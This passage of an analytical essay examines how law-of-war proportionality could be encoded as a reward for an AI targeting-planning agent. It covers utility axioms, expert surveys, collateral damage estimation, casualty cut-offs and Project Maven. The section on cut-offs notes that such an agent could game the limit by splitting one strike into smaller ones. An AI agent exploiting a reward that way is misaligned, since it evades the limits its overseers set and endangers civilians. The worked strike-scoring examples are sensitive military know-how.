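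To find the third element, Noll goes back to the Greek word behind "proportionality", *analogia*, which originally meant a comparison of two relations. For example, a point is to a line as a spring is to a river, and this comparison doesn't require measuring the point against the spring. Similarly, civilian losses might relate to the third element as military advantage does. In the medieval theology that developed this idea, everything ultimately related to God. Noll suggests that international lawyers have put sovereignty in God's place, and warns that a commander who thinks only of their own state's sovereignty will treat foreign civilians paternalistically. Noll would replace sovereignty with the *demos*, the people as a political community. A commander would have to think of the endangered civilians as such a community and preserve what it could still become.

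Noll seems right that things can only be compared in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some philosophers similarly think calling one thing better than another makes no sense until someone says in what respect. A designer who describes R as "how good the plan is" should therefore be able to say what the plan is good for.

The *demos* is not much help with ordinary strikes, however. Annihilating a state would destroy its people as a political community, but whether two or 20 people die near a command post hardly affects that community's survival, and commanders have to weigh differences of this kind. A third element also doesn't have to come with a unit. For example, we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo by their creativity, even though nobody has a unit for it.

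### What a consistent chooser reveals

Defenders of a common scale can answer that commanders weigh these values against each other all the time, and that preferring the raid to the large bomb already puts a limit on s/c. Someone who chooses consistently behaves as if they were maximizing a number. By this argument, an exchange rate already exists and is only hidden when people refuse to write it down.

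The mathematics behind this argument is solid and comes mostly from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s, but it depends on several conditions. One is completeness, which requires the chooser to judge, for any two plans, that one is better or that both are equally good. The commander who is stuck between the bomb and the raid doesn't satisfy it. Ordering the raid anyway wouldn't change this, because people can pick an option without judging it better, so a single choice is weaker evidence of a ranking than the argument requires.

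Transitivity is easier to accept. If the raid is better than the large bomb and the large bomb is better than the small bomb, the raid must be better than the small bomb. Few people would break this rule on purpose. But three officers who each follow it can break it as a group if they decide by majority vote.

Continuity excludes infinite exchange rates. It requires that if a chooser ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. A commander who would never give up a soldier to spare any number of civilians violates this condition, and would have to refuse a one-in-a-billion risk to one soldier even if taking it saved all 20 civilians. Hardly anybody who claims to put soldiers first would go that far, so continuity seems reasonable here.

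Independence means that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two plans doesn't change which is better. If the raid beats the bomb, it still beats the bomb when bad weather gives both a 50 percent chance of cancellation. But suppose a bomber could approach from the east or the west, and each route would kill ten people in a different village. If the routes are equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than just picking one. Many people think the coin is fairer, and the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. People who object could keep independence by counting the unfairness as an additional harm, but R has no term for it.

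A chooser who meets these four conditions has a score for every outcome and prefers whichever gamble has the higher average score. The score could multiply civilian deaths by soldiers' deaths instead of adding a separate term for each. It is a sum of separate terms, one for each value, only if the chooser also satisfies additive independence, which means caring about how likely each amount of advantage, civilian harm and own losses is, but not about which amounts occur together.

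Consider two risky attacks that both gain 10 units of advantage:

| Attack | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 civilians and 5 soldiers die | nobody dies |
| Second | 20 civilians die | 5 soldiers die |

In both attacks, the civilians have a 50 percent chance of dying and so do the soldiers. At c = 0.1 and s = 0.5, both attacks score 7.75, and additive independence requires the commander to be indifferent between them. But a commander who fears that the deaths of both groups would end public support for the war could reasonably prefer the second attack, and one who wants some chance that nobody dies could reasonably prefer the first. Real commanders probably violate additive independence more easily than any of the other conditions.

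Even a chooser who satisfies all five conditions need not have a constant exchange rate. Take someone who ranks gambles by the average of this score:

M − 0.005·H² − 0.5·L

This is a sum of separate terms, but each additional civilian death lowers the score by more than the last. The third death lowers it by 0.025 and the 21st by 0.205. A soldier's death always lowers it by 0.5, which is 20 times the effect of the third civilian death but less than two and a half times the effect of the 21st. For c to be constant, the chooser would also have to care only about the average number of civilian deaths, and not about the risk of a much higher toll.

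People seem able to trade lives consistently without trading them at a constant rate. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked 1,745 people how an invented country should end a war it was certain to win (*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, 2022). The country could keep fighting, which would kill only soldiers, bomb enemy civilians to force an earlier surrender, or do some of each. Everyone answered 21 versions twice, with different facts about who had supported or volunteered for the war. The number of soldiers saved per civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7.

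The 21 answers could contradict one another in up to 152 ways, and a person answering at random would typically produce 61 contradictions. In the version where neither civilians nor soldiers had wanted the war, 71 percent of people had no contradictions. Most people also chose a compromise at least once, killing some civilians to save some soldiers. Someone with a constant exchange rate would have no reason to prefer a compromise, because they would spare every civilian when bombing saved too few soldiers per civilian killed, and bomb as much as possible when it saved enough.

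Guzmán and colleagues fitted a curve to the average answers in this version. It implies that saving one more civilian is worth saving about 1.25 more soldiers when the plan saves equal numbers of each, and about 2.5 more when the plan saves four times as many soldiers as civilians. The weights also depended on consent. Civilians counted about the same as soldiers if the civilians had supported the war, and much more if the soldiers had volunteered.

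This is decent evidence that people can put civilians' and soldiers' lives on one scale, which bears on s/c. It isn't evidence about c itself, because the war's outcome was fixed and nobody had to weigh lives against military advantage. The bombing was also a deliberate attack on civilians, so the deaths weren't incidental harm. The psychologist Joshua Greene has since disputed how the study portrayed his theory of moral judgment, and *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answers that the theory can't explain compromises this consistent. Their dispute is about which mental process produces the answers, which matters little to a designer who only wants the exchange rate.

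More importantly, the answers are easy to change. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave a simplified version of the dilemma to 62 American military cadets who had worked with a human or robot adviser for three months. At first, 61 percent chose a compromise. The adviser then recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answers. When the adviser recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answers. Human and robot advisers had almost the same effect. Every cadet received advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. Even so, an engineer who inferred s/c from these cadets' answers would get different ratios depending on which advice the cadets had just heard.

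### Asking experts for a number

People who know the law or have commanded troops might give more consistent answers. The Quebec experts believed that training on scenarios gives officers shared standards, and that comparing advantage with harm becomes more natural with practice. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts' judgments agree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialize in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read two military scenarios and judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

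The experts and officers responded to the relevant facts, but their answers didn't converge. Among both academics and officers, the level of agreement differed a lot between Americans and non-Americans. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, at least in these hypothetical attacks. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who co-wrote the study, told the Israel Democracy Institute that the missing piece was a "coefficient", the number that turns an amount of military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. In the weighted sum this is 1/c. He said the researchers had hoped experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't".

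*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), by three of the study's researchers, revisits the results. It argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance, and proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding.

The disagreement doesn't show that advantage and civilian harm lack a common scale. Buyers disagree about what a house is worth even though they all value it in dollars. Two officers might accept different tolls because they have different values of c, because they rate the target differently, or because at least one of them has no stable rate. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the scenarios didn't put a number on the military value. The argument about revealed exchange rates also depends on each person trading consistently, and two scenarios are too few to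 show whether they do.

An exercise that Noll recounts suggests that a common unit wouldn't have produced agreement. In 2002, lawyers in the Israeli military's international law department wrote down how many Palestinian bachelors aged 18 to 45 could die to stop another from killing one Israeli man in the same age range. They had to compare only lives with lives, without estimating military advantage. Their answers ranged from zero to "as many as needed". Daniel Reisner, who headed the department, answered two, and noticed that younger people tended to give higher numbers and that the answers correlated with political outlook. This is an anecdote that Reisner told journalists years later. Still, if lawyers from one department can disagree this much when everything is measured in lives, disagreement among experts is weak evidence about whether a common unit exists.

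The disagreement does show that a designer can't ask one expert for c and treat the answer as the value the law sets. A program fitted to the American officers' answers in *Unreliable Protection* would probably accept more civilian deaths than one fitted to the Israeli officers' answers. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes that armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating the harm afterwards. That may be good advice for an army, but a designer still needs a value for c to compute the weighted sum.

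## Turning expected civilian harm into a number

The program multiplies c by H, the number of civilian deaths that the planners expect, so an error in H distorts the score even if everybody agrees about c. Armies estimate H through collateral damage estimation, a procedure for predicting incidental harm before a strike. The full American instructions are classified, but *'Excessive' ambiguity* (Wright, 2012) reproduces an unclassified summary. The French military's doctrine center, CICDE, has published its own version, *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), which it describes as fully interoperable with the American and NATO method.

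### Five levels of analysis

Before estimating anything, French planners must confirm that the target is lawful, that they have identified it correctly and that their rules of engagement allow the attack. They then work through up to five levels of estimation and can stop at the first one whose criteria the plan meets.

At level 1, the nearest civilians are far enough away that the attacker could use any conventional weapon. At level 2, the planners compare the weapon's accuracy with the size of the target, and a small or medium-sized building requires a guided bomb. At level 3, they look up the safety distance for each particular munition. A fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the building or underground shortens this distance, because fewer fragments fly outward. At level 4, trained specialists consider every remaining way to limit the effects, and in the American version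 they also look at what kinds of buildings stand nearby. Level 5 is for plans where some harm looks unavoidable, and the planners estimate how many casualties to expect only at this level.

Higher levels also require more senior approval for the strike and restrict the choice of weapons more tightly. Some targets, such as sites that might release chemical or radioactive material, always get the highest level. According to CICDE, the person deciding weighs the estimate against the military advantage, and the estimate itself neither authorizes nor prohibits an attack. Wright, a military lawyer who advised an American headquarters in Iraq, found the American method useful but objected that it has no standard for how much harm is excessive.

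Four of the five levels don't produce an H, which is awkward for someone building a planning agent. A plan that passes at one of these levels exposes nearby civilians to a fixed risk of death or injury, which the French defence staff sets and can vary by theater of operations. The doctrine gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples. Entering zero for all these plans would leave out harm that adds up over many strikes. If ten people near each target face a 1 percent risk, 200 strikes will injure or kill about 20 people, and at 10 percent the figure is 200.

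French planners estimate the danger to friendly troops near the target separately, using different distances, and the defence staff can accept more or less risk depending on the circumstances. This estimate would give the designer the small part of L that comes from the attacker's own bombs.

### A worked estimate

Planners estimate casualties by multiplying the area the weapon affects by the number of people they expect per unit of area, then by the share of those people they expect to die. Population density depends on the type of building and the time of day, and American planners have a reference table for it.

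Suppose the large bomb from the earlier example would wreck 1,000 square meters of an apartment building next to the command post:

| | At night | During working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Affected floor area | 1,000 m² | 1,000 m² |
| People per 100 m² | 4 | 1.5 |
| People in the affected area | 40 | 15 |
| Share expected to die | 50% | 50% |
| H | 20 | 7.5 |

The night estimate is the H of 20 from the earlier table. With c = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the bomb scores 8 and the raid 7.3, so a program planning a night attack picks the bomb.

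Now suppose that families who fled fighting elsewhere have moved in, and the affected area holds 120 people at night. The expected toll is then 60, and the bomb would score 4. The program still picks the bomb because it uses the planners' estimate of 40 people. The raid scores higher once H passes 27, which happens when more than 54 people are in the affected area, only 14 more than the planners assumed.

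Uncertainty on this scale is normal. In one of Wright's hypothetical cases, planners have good intelligence about an apartment block but can only estimate that 36 to 72 civilians may be inside at any given time. If half of them would die, H is between 18 and 36. The large bomb then scores 8.2 with 18 deaths, which is above the raid, and 6.4 with 36 deaths, which is below it. The other inputs are uncertain too, and the errors multiply. If all three inputs are each 30 percent higher than the planners assumed, H is 44 instead of 20.

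The planners' data can also be old. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the trade publication Defense Daily that the estimates used historical census figures. A designer can't fix old data, but the program could at least compute R at both ends of a plausible range and, if the ranking changes, warn the staff that the building is worth another look.

### What the estimate leaves out

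The French method calculates the effects of blast and fragments. CICDE acknowledges that the method can't account for unpredictable events, such as civilians suddenly walking into the area.

Estimates of civilian harm can also miss secondary explosions. On March 17, 2017, an American aircraft bombed two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul. According to the Pentagon's investigation, as Defense Daily reports it, the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had also stopped the Americans from filming the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the approving officer would have refused the strike with that knowledge.

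People also die later because a strike cut off water, power or medical care. Under French doctrine, planners should make a particular effort to estimate such effects. But if a hospital loses power, the number of patients who die depends on how long the generators last and whether anyone can move them, and a table of blast distances doesn't cover either factor. A count of deaths also leaves out mental harm, displacement and lost livelihoods.

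H also leaves out civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for fighters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a possible case from the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find people and vehicles in surveillance footage, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three people inside died, and the third lost an arm. The survivor says they were farm laborers on their way home, which the US military disputes. If the survivor is right, even a perfect calculation of blast effects would have put the expected civilian deaths in that vehicle at zero.

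Most of these omissions make H too low, so they won't average out over many strikes. Some errors make H too high, for instance when the residents of a building have already fled. A designer could multiply every estimate by a correction factor, but choosing one would require records of how past estimates compared with the actual harm.

### Counting children for more

So far H has counted every civilian death as 1. Some international lawyers argue that if attackers know, or could reasonably find out, that children are in the target area, they have a legal duty to give harm to those children more weight. The proportionality rule doesn't mention age, but these lawyers point out that other parts of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol give children special protection. The law gives some civilian objects more weight than others, so a historic bridge counts for more than an ordinary one.

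They also rely on military practice. They interviewed ten people who serve or have served in the Israeli, Indian, Canadian, Dutch or Sri Lankan military. None was indifferent to children in a strike zone, but the effect of children's presence on decisions varied widely. An Israeli military lawyer described a basic rule against killing children in targeted killings, though the war in Gaza has since changed what the army accepts. Ten interviews are weak evidence of what armies do, especially since people approached from several other militaries, including the American and British ones, were reluctant to discuss the subject.

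In the formula, the proposal replaces H with

adult deaths + k × child deaths

where k is greater than 1. The argument doesn't say how much greater. Reisner, the former Israeli military lawyer, has asked whether a child counts as one adult or as five, and complained that the law gives no answer.

If every target has the same mix of ages, setting k only rescales c. Suppose 40 percent of the people at each target are children and k is 3. The weighted toll is then 1.8 times the plain count at every target, which has the same effect as raising c by 80 percent. The weight k does more than rescale c only when the planners know that the mix of ages differs between targets, for example because one target is near a school during lessons.

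Most of the Quebec experts gave every civilian life the same weight, and some people fear that if children count for more, other civilians will count for less. The lawyers who favor the extra weight reply that protecting children takes nothing away from anybody else. That is true when an attacker judges a single attack, because a higher k can only make the attack harder to justify, but it isn't true when an agent chooses between attacks. If one plan would kill three adults and another, with the same military advantage, would kill two children, the agent picks the second plan at k = 1 and the first at k = 2. Many people would accept the deaths of three adults to save two children, but the higher weight does leave the adults with less protection.

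The weight's effect also depends on somebody recognizing a child from the air. In February 2010, an American drone crew was watching three trucks in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. Analysts reported one or two children nearby, the crew objected, and the analysts changed their description to "adolescents". One analyst later defined an adolescent as someone aged seven to 13 and considered dangerous in war. The drone crew relayed the attack order to two helicopters without mentioning possible children. Between 16 and 23 people died, all of them civilians according to the military's investigation, and the injured included children aged five, 12 and 14. No value of k would have affected this attack, because the people in the trucks weren't counted as civilians.

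### Casualty cut-off values

Until 2018, American commanders also used casualty cut-off values (NCVs). If a strike would probably kill more civilians than the value allowed, the commander had to get approval from a higher authority, who could be the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president.

A cut-off of 10 therefore determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Ten expected deaths could still be excessive, and the attacker must take feasible precautions in any case. Exceeding the cut-off doesn't automatically make a strike unlawful, because a more senior officer may approve it.

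A designer looking for a ready-made number might nevertheless put the cut-off into the reward. The agent would then treat harm as free up to ten deaths and forbidden above that. The table compares this misreading with a weighted sum, using three invented strikes with no own losses:

| Strike | M | H | Score with the cut-off as a reward term | Score at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot at noon | 5.1 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
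| Depot at midnight | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Enemy headquarters | 100 | 11 | forbidden | 98.9 |

With the cut-off as a reward term, the agent attacks the depot at noon and kills ten people to gain a tenth of a unit. It can't attack the headquarters at all, though a real commander would have asked for permission. It could also get around the limit by splitting an attack that would kill 12 people into two that would kill six each. A later section covers thresholds as mathematical objectives.

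Officers could ask for a higher cut-off, so it doesn't fix how much military advantage justifies each civilian death either. According to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air war against the Islamic State, the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. But Gersten recalls telephoning General Lloyd Austin, then the regional commander, to ask for 15, and says that Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". A value of zero therefore didn't mean that no military advantage could justify a single death.

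### American and Israeli values

Some accounts give 2011 as the year the United States introduced these values. Defense Daily traces the practice to October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Gersten, who was there, says that a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar weren't civilians, and Omar drove away. Several months later, Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, held a conference to set casualty limits in advance. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003, and officers were using the term NCV by 2011. The accounts are consistent if 2011 is the date of the term rather than the practice.

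For much of Barack Obama's presidency, the value for most targets was zero, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it "did not find them to be either effective or useful".

Journalists have reported much higher Israeli values since Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the day of the attack let officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike, and that in a few cases senior Israeli commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100. The army told the Times that its rules had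 changed but that its forces had consistently acted within the law. It told +972 that it assesses each target individually and doesn't strike when the expected harm would be excessive.

Both reports relied heavily on unnamed officers, but they broadly agree on the figures, which makes them more credible. *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) had already inferred from a strike on Jabalia that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was "multiples greater" than America's in the war against the Islamic State. One strike is weak evidence for a whole army's policy, though the later reports support the same conclusion.

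### Do the numbers restrain commanders?

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey thinks that cut-off values of this kind do harm. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) treats them as part of a longer trend toward turning legal and ethical judgments into thresholds and statistics, which AI decision-support systems could entrench because they process so many targets so quickly. Part of the argument rests on anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they saw early. A commander who knows that 20 deaths fall within the limit may regard a strike that will probably kill 15 as settled. The staff then check whether the toll is below 20 and pay less attention to precautions that could have reduced it to five.

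According to the American law-of-war scholar Geoffrey Corn, the values were meant to make commanders refer difficult decisions to their superiors, not to define how much harm the law accepts.

Gersten's memory of the 2002 conference fits Dorsey's worry better. As Gersten recalls it, Central Command wanted a number that would make the lawyers stand down, so that if the number was six and four bystanders were present, the commander could go ahead. This is the recollection of one officer who resented the lawyers' interference, but it suggests that a number intended to trigger a referral can easily become permission for any strike below it.

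Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defends the values. She told Defense Daily that without them or something similar, "you don't have the forcing mechanism" that makes officers discuss what civilian harm is acceptable before they enter a new theater. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, said there was strong evidence that lower values lead to better outcomes for civilians. The lower values may not fully explain those outcomes, because a headquarters that can set a value of one is probably also fighting a slower war, with more time to watch each target. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a value of zero backfires because it prolongs the war and gives a group like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

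Dorsey and Holewinski could both be right. If commanders anchor on the number they are given, a low number will restrain them and a high one will encourage them. The anchoring argument is therefore much stronger against a cut-off of 20 than against a cut-off of zero. Measuring the effect would take an experiment in which officers judge the same strikes with and without a cut-off.

### Comparing estimates with outcomes

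A cut-off also can't work properly if the estimates are wrong. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years working on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon compare predicted deaths with actual ones. Investigators visited strike sites in Afghanistan until 2015. The Pentagon replied that it regularly updates its method, and that it generally isn't practical to measure how well one estimation tool reduces casualties because so many other things affect them. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the American Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said such statistics are needed because predicted and actual harm differ.

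Lewis has the better argument. Isolating a tool's effect on casualties is hard, but checking its predictions only requires recording them and counting the deaths. If 100 strikes with a combined estimate of 50 deaths killed 120 people, a designer would know to multiply H by about 2.4. A single factor would be an improvement, though it wouldn't account for disasters like the one in Mosul, where the deaths from one strike exceeded the sum of many accurate estimates.

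Counts of civilian deaths vary widely by source, though. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions in Somalia have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while American forces have confirmed five deaths. Airwars relies on local reports and includes those it considers reasonably well supported, as well as deaths the military has confirmed. Calibrating H against Airwars' figures instead of the official count would make the correction factor at least 18 times as large.

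In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a study of what happened in Somalia after Project Maven arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. The study compares the strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures:

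| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths are explained by the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. With so few strikes, chance alone could explain the difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5.

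The comparison can't show that Maven caused any of this. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the rules for strikes changed around the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement to be nearly certain that a strike wouldn't hurt civilians. More junior commanders also gained the authority to approve strikes. These changes could explain the whole increase. Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

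Deaths per strike is also an incomplete measure, because total deaths depend on the number of strikes too. One of Maven's aims is to find more targets and find them faster, so the program may have caused some of the additional strikes. Similarly, a planning agent that finds twice as many attacks with positive scores could kill twice as many civilians, even if every H is accurate.

The study doesn't directly measure the accuracy of estimates, because it counts deaths without comparing them with what the planners expected before each strike. That comparison would need both numbers, and governments seldom publish either. But in August 2026, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department had acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025. In Somalia, the American command responsible stopped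 sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and American forces carried out at least 104 airstrikes there between January and the end of November 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

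## How much own losses should count

Even with a perfect estimate of H, an army still has to decide how much to risk to lower it. In the choice between the large bomb and the raid, the program sends soldiers only when s/c is below 3.6. People disagree about what this ratio should be and where in the formula a soldier's safety belongs.

Someone who says that soldiers' safety matters may mean that it is part of the military advantage, that it limits which precautions an army can feasibly take, or that soldiers' lives have value apart from their use in the war. A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Safety as an advantage would go into M, and a limit on precautions would remove some plans before the program scores them. Only the third claim needs the separate term L.

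### Is soldiers' safety a military advantage?

The treaty text has no rule on how much an attacker's own losses should count. Neuman (2004), in *Applying the Rule of Proportionality*, concludes that the law doesn't explicitly require commanders to risk soldiers' lives to reduce civilian casualties, but sees moral reasons for such a duty in some situations. Lawyers could read the duty into existing rules, or into the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that invokes humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies.

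Supporters of counting safety in M argue that losing soldiers and equipment in an attack reduces what an army gains from it. Australia and New Zealand declared on joining the Protocol that military advantage includes "the security of attacking forces". Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, add that if safety didn't count, soldiers couldn't return fire when there was any chance of harming a civilian. This seems overstated, since killing an enemy who is shooting is a military advantage anyway. Their better example is an enemy plan to assassinate the army's chief of staff, which only an attack on the enemy force can prevent. Few people would call off the attack because it would kill two foreign civilians to save one officer.

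The experts at Quebec generally agreed that protecting troops under fire counts as military advantage. Gisel reports that they thought destroying a tank about to shoot at soldiers brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank at rest. But many of them rejected counting soldiers' safety in planned operations. An army can keep its soldiers safe by staying at home, so their safety isn't a gain from the attack. Counting it would also let a commander justify more civilian deaths by sending more soldiers into danger.

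One expert gave an example based on NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. Suppose that destroying a target would justify at most five civilian deaths. A pilot who flies low will kill five civilians and might be shot down, while a pilot who flies high will kill seven and come back safely. The expert thought the attacker couldn't justify the two extra deaths by adding the pilot's safety to the value of the target.

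In the formula, let the target be worth 5 units, set c to 1, and suppose that the danger to a low-flying pilot counts for 3 units:

| Option | Danger subtracted as a loss | Safety added to the high flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fly high | 5 − 7 = −2 | 5 − 7 + 3 = 1 |
| Fly low | 5 − 5 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 |

The high flight scores 1 unit more than the low one in both columns, but "no attack" scores highest in the first column and the high flight scores highest in the second. The second column is wrong because a pilot who stays on the ground is also safe, so "no attack" should get the same 3 units. A program that subtracts losses avoids this mistake. It also handles troops under fire correctly, as long as the designer gives "no attack" an L above zero, because not attacking leaves them in danger.

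Cohen and Zlotogorski take a position between these camps in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* (2021). They would always count soldiers' safety as part of the advantage, but give it the least weight in planned attacks, more when a unit comes across civilians during an operation, and the most when a unit is under attack. A program could use a different weight for each of these situations. The large bomb and the raid are both planned attacks, so they would get the lowest weight, though Cohen and Zlotogorski don't think any agreed formula could be used to set that weight.

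### Risk and feasible precautions

Soldiers' safety has a firmer legal place in the duty to take precautions. States define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Gisel reports that the safety of the attacker's forces is undoubtedly relevant to what is feasible, even in planned operations. But it can't excuse every refusal to take risks. The British lawyer A.P.V. Rogers stated in 1982 that soldiers "must accept some element of risk to themselves", a rule lawyers still quote.

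Bohrer and Osiel use this duty to give soldiers' right to life a legal role. They count a soldier's usefulness as part of the military advantage, while the right to life sets a minimum level of personal safety that no precaution may push soldiers below. Unlike s, this minimum isn't an exchange rate, so if the raid is too dangerous, soldiers have no duty to carry it out, however many civilians it would spare.

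L can't express such a minimum, because it counts expected deaths but not the soldiers who share the risk. If the army expects five soldiers to die in the raid, L is 5 whether it sends 500, who each run a 1 percent risk, or six, who each run a risk of about 83 percent. A designer would have to check the risk per soldier separately and rule out raids that exceed a limit. Even if the raid were ruled out, the bomb would still have to pass the proportionality test to be lawful.

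### Counting a soldier twice

Someone who accepts that soldiers are useful and that their lives also have value in themselves may want to count them in both M and L. This can penalize the same death twice, and even a small error of this kind can change the decision.

If c = 0.1 and s = 0.3, a ratio of 3, the raid scores 10 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 8.3 and the large bomb scores 8, so the program picks the raid. If the planners then lower the raid's M from 10 to 9.5 because losing five people will weaken the unit, the raid scores 7.8 and the program picks the bomb. Each soldier's death now lowers the raid's score by 0.4, with 0.3 coming from L and 0.1 from M. The effective ratio is therefore 4, although the ratio in the code is still 3.

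Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, objects on moral grounds to crediting soldiers with a human being's full value and then adding something for their usefulness. He considers this double counting, because an army can order its soldiers to die for the mission, and treating a soldier as an asset means setting aside that person's own interest in surviving. Luban also asks why only soldiers should get credit for what they might do later, when a dead civilian might have been a surgeon who would have saved thousands.

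Bohrer and Osiel reply that soldiers have two kinds of value. Their right to life is constant, but their usefulness varies, so a platoon that the army needs for a second operation is worth more than one whose work is done.

Bohrer and Osiel are right that own losses can legitimately count in both s and M, depending on how the designer chose s. If s covers only the value of a soldier's life, the weakening of the unit is a separate loss and belongs in M. If the designer estimated s from commanders' choices between plans, it probably already includes the soldier's military usefulness, because commanders care about their soldiers for both reasons. Lowering M as well would then count that usefulness twice.

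### Whose lives come first

The best-known ethical dispute about this trade-off began in 2005, when two Israelis, the philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin, proposed a code of ethics for fighting terrorism. Their code ranks whom a state should protect: first its own civilians and others under its effective control, then its soldiers, and then foreign civilians outside its control. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that a state needs a compelling reason to endanger one. They also argue that a state isn't responsible for terrorists mixing with civilians in territory it doesn't control. In their view, its soldiers should still try to limit harm to bystanders there, but not by putting themselves at greater risk. Kasher would therefore bomb a building that holds both terrorists and civilians instead of storming it, even though bombing would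 kill more civilians. According to Bohrer and Osiel, Kasher and Yadlin don't consider whether the answer should change when the risk to soldiers is very small.

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that the important distinction is between people who fight and people who don't. Luban sets out their main example, in which Hezbollah seizes a kibbutz and the Israeli army has to retake it. In four versions of the case, the civilians inside are Israelis, American Jews who support Israel, American Jews who came to protest against it, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought in as human shields. The cases differ only in the civilians' nationality or opinions, so Margalit and Walzer conclude that the soldiers must take the same risks in all four.

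This is a strong argument for consistency, but it doesn't give a number for how much own losses should count. Few armies would bomb 18 of their own civilians to save five soldiers, but one that would could treat the Lebanese villagers the same way without contradicting itself. Margalit and Walzer say that soldiers needn't take suicidal risks or risks that make the mission impossibly difficult. They do think soldiers must accept some risk, because merely not intending to kill civilians isn't enough and soldiers have to show that they intend not to kill them.

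Luban reaches a similar conclusion using a "risk transfer ratio", which is the additional risk that a tactic puts on civilians divided by the risk that it spares soldiers. For the bomb and the raid, this ratio is 3.6. Luban argues that soldiers may not choose a tactic with a ratio above one, because all lives have equal worth. The limit may even be considerably lower, Luban adds, because accepting danger to protect the innocent is part of a soldier's profession, as it is for firefighters. This puts s/c at one or lower.

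Luban does not think the ratio settles everything, and uses a case from Walzer to explain why. In the First World War, Frank Richards, a British soldier, had to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. He shouted a warning first in case there were civilians inside. Suppose that shouting at a cellar full of Germans carries a 50 percent chance of injury, while throwing a grenade without warning is certain to kill or injure any civilians. If only one cellar in ten holds Germans, the risk from shouting falls to 5 percent, and Luban gives the ratio as 20 to 1. (It should be 18 to 1 if the other nine cellars hold one civilian each.) Luban thinks a 5 percent risk may be fair to ask of a soldier but 50 percent is too much, whatever the ratio.

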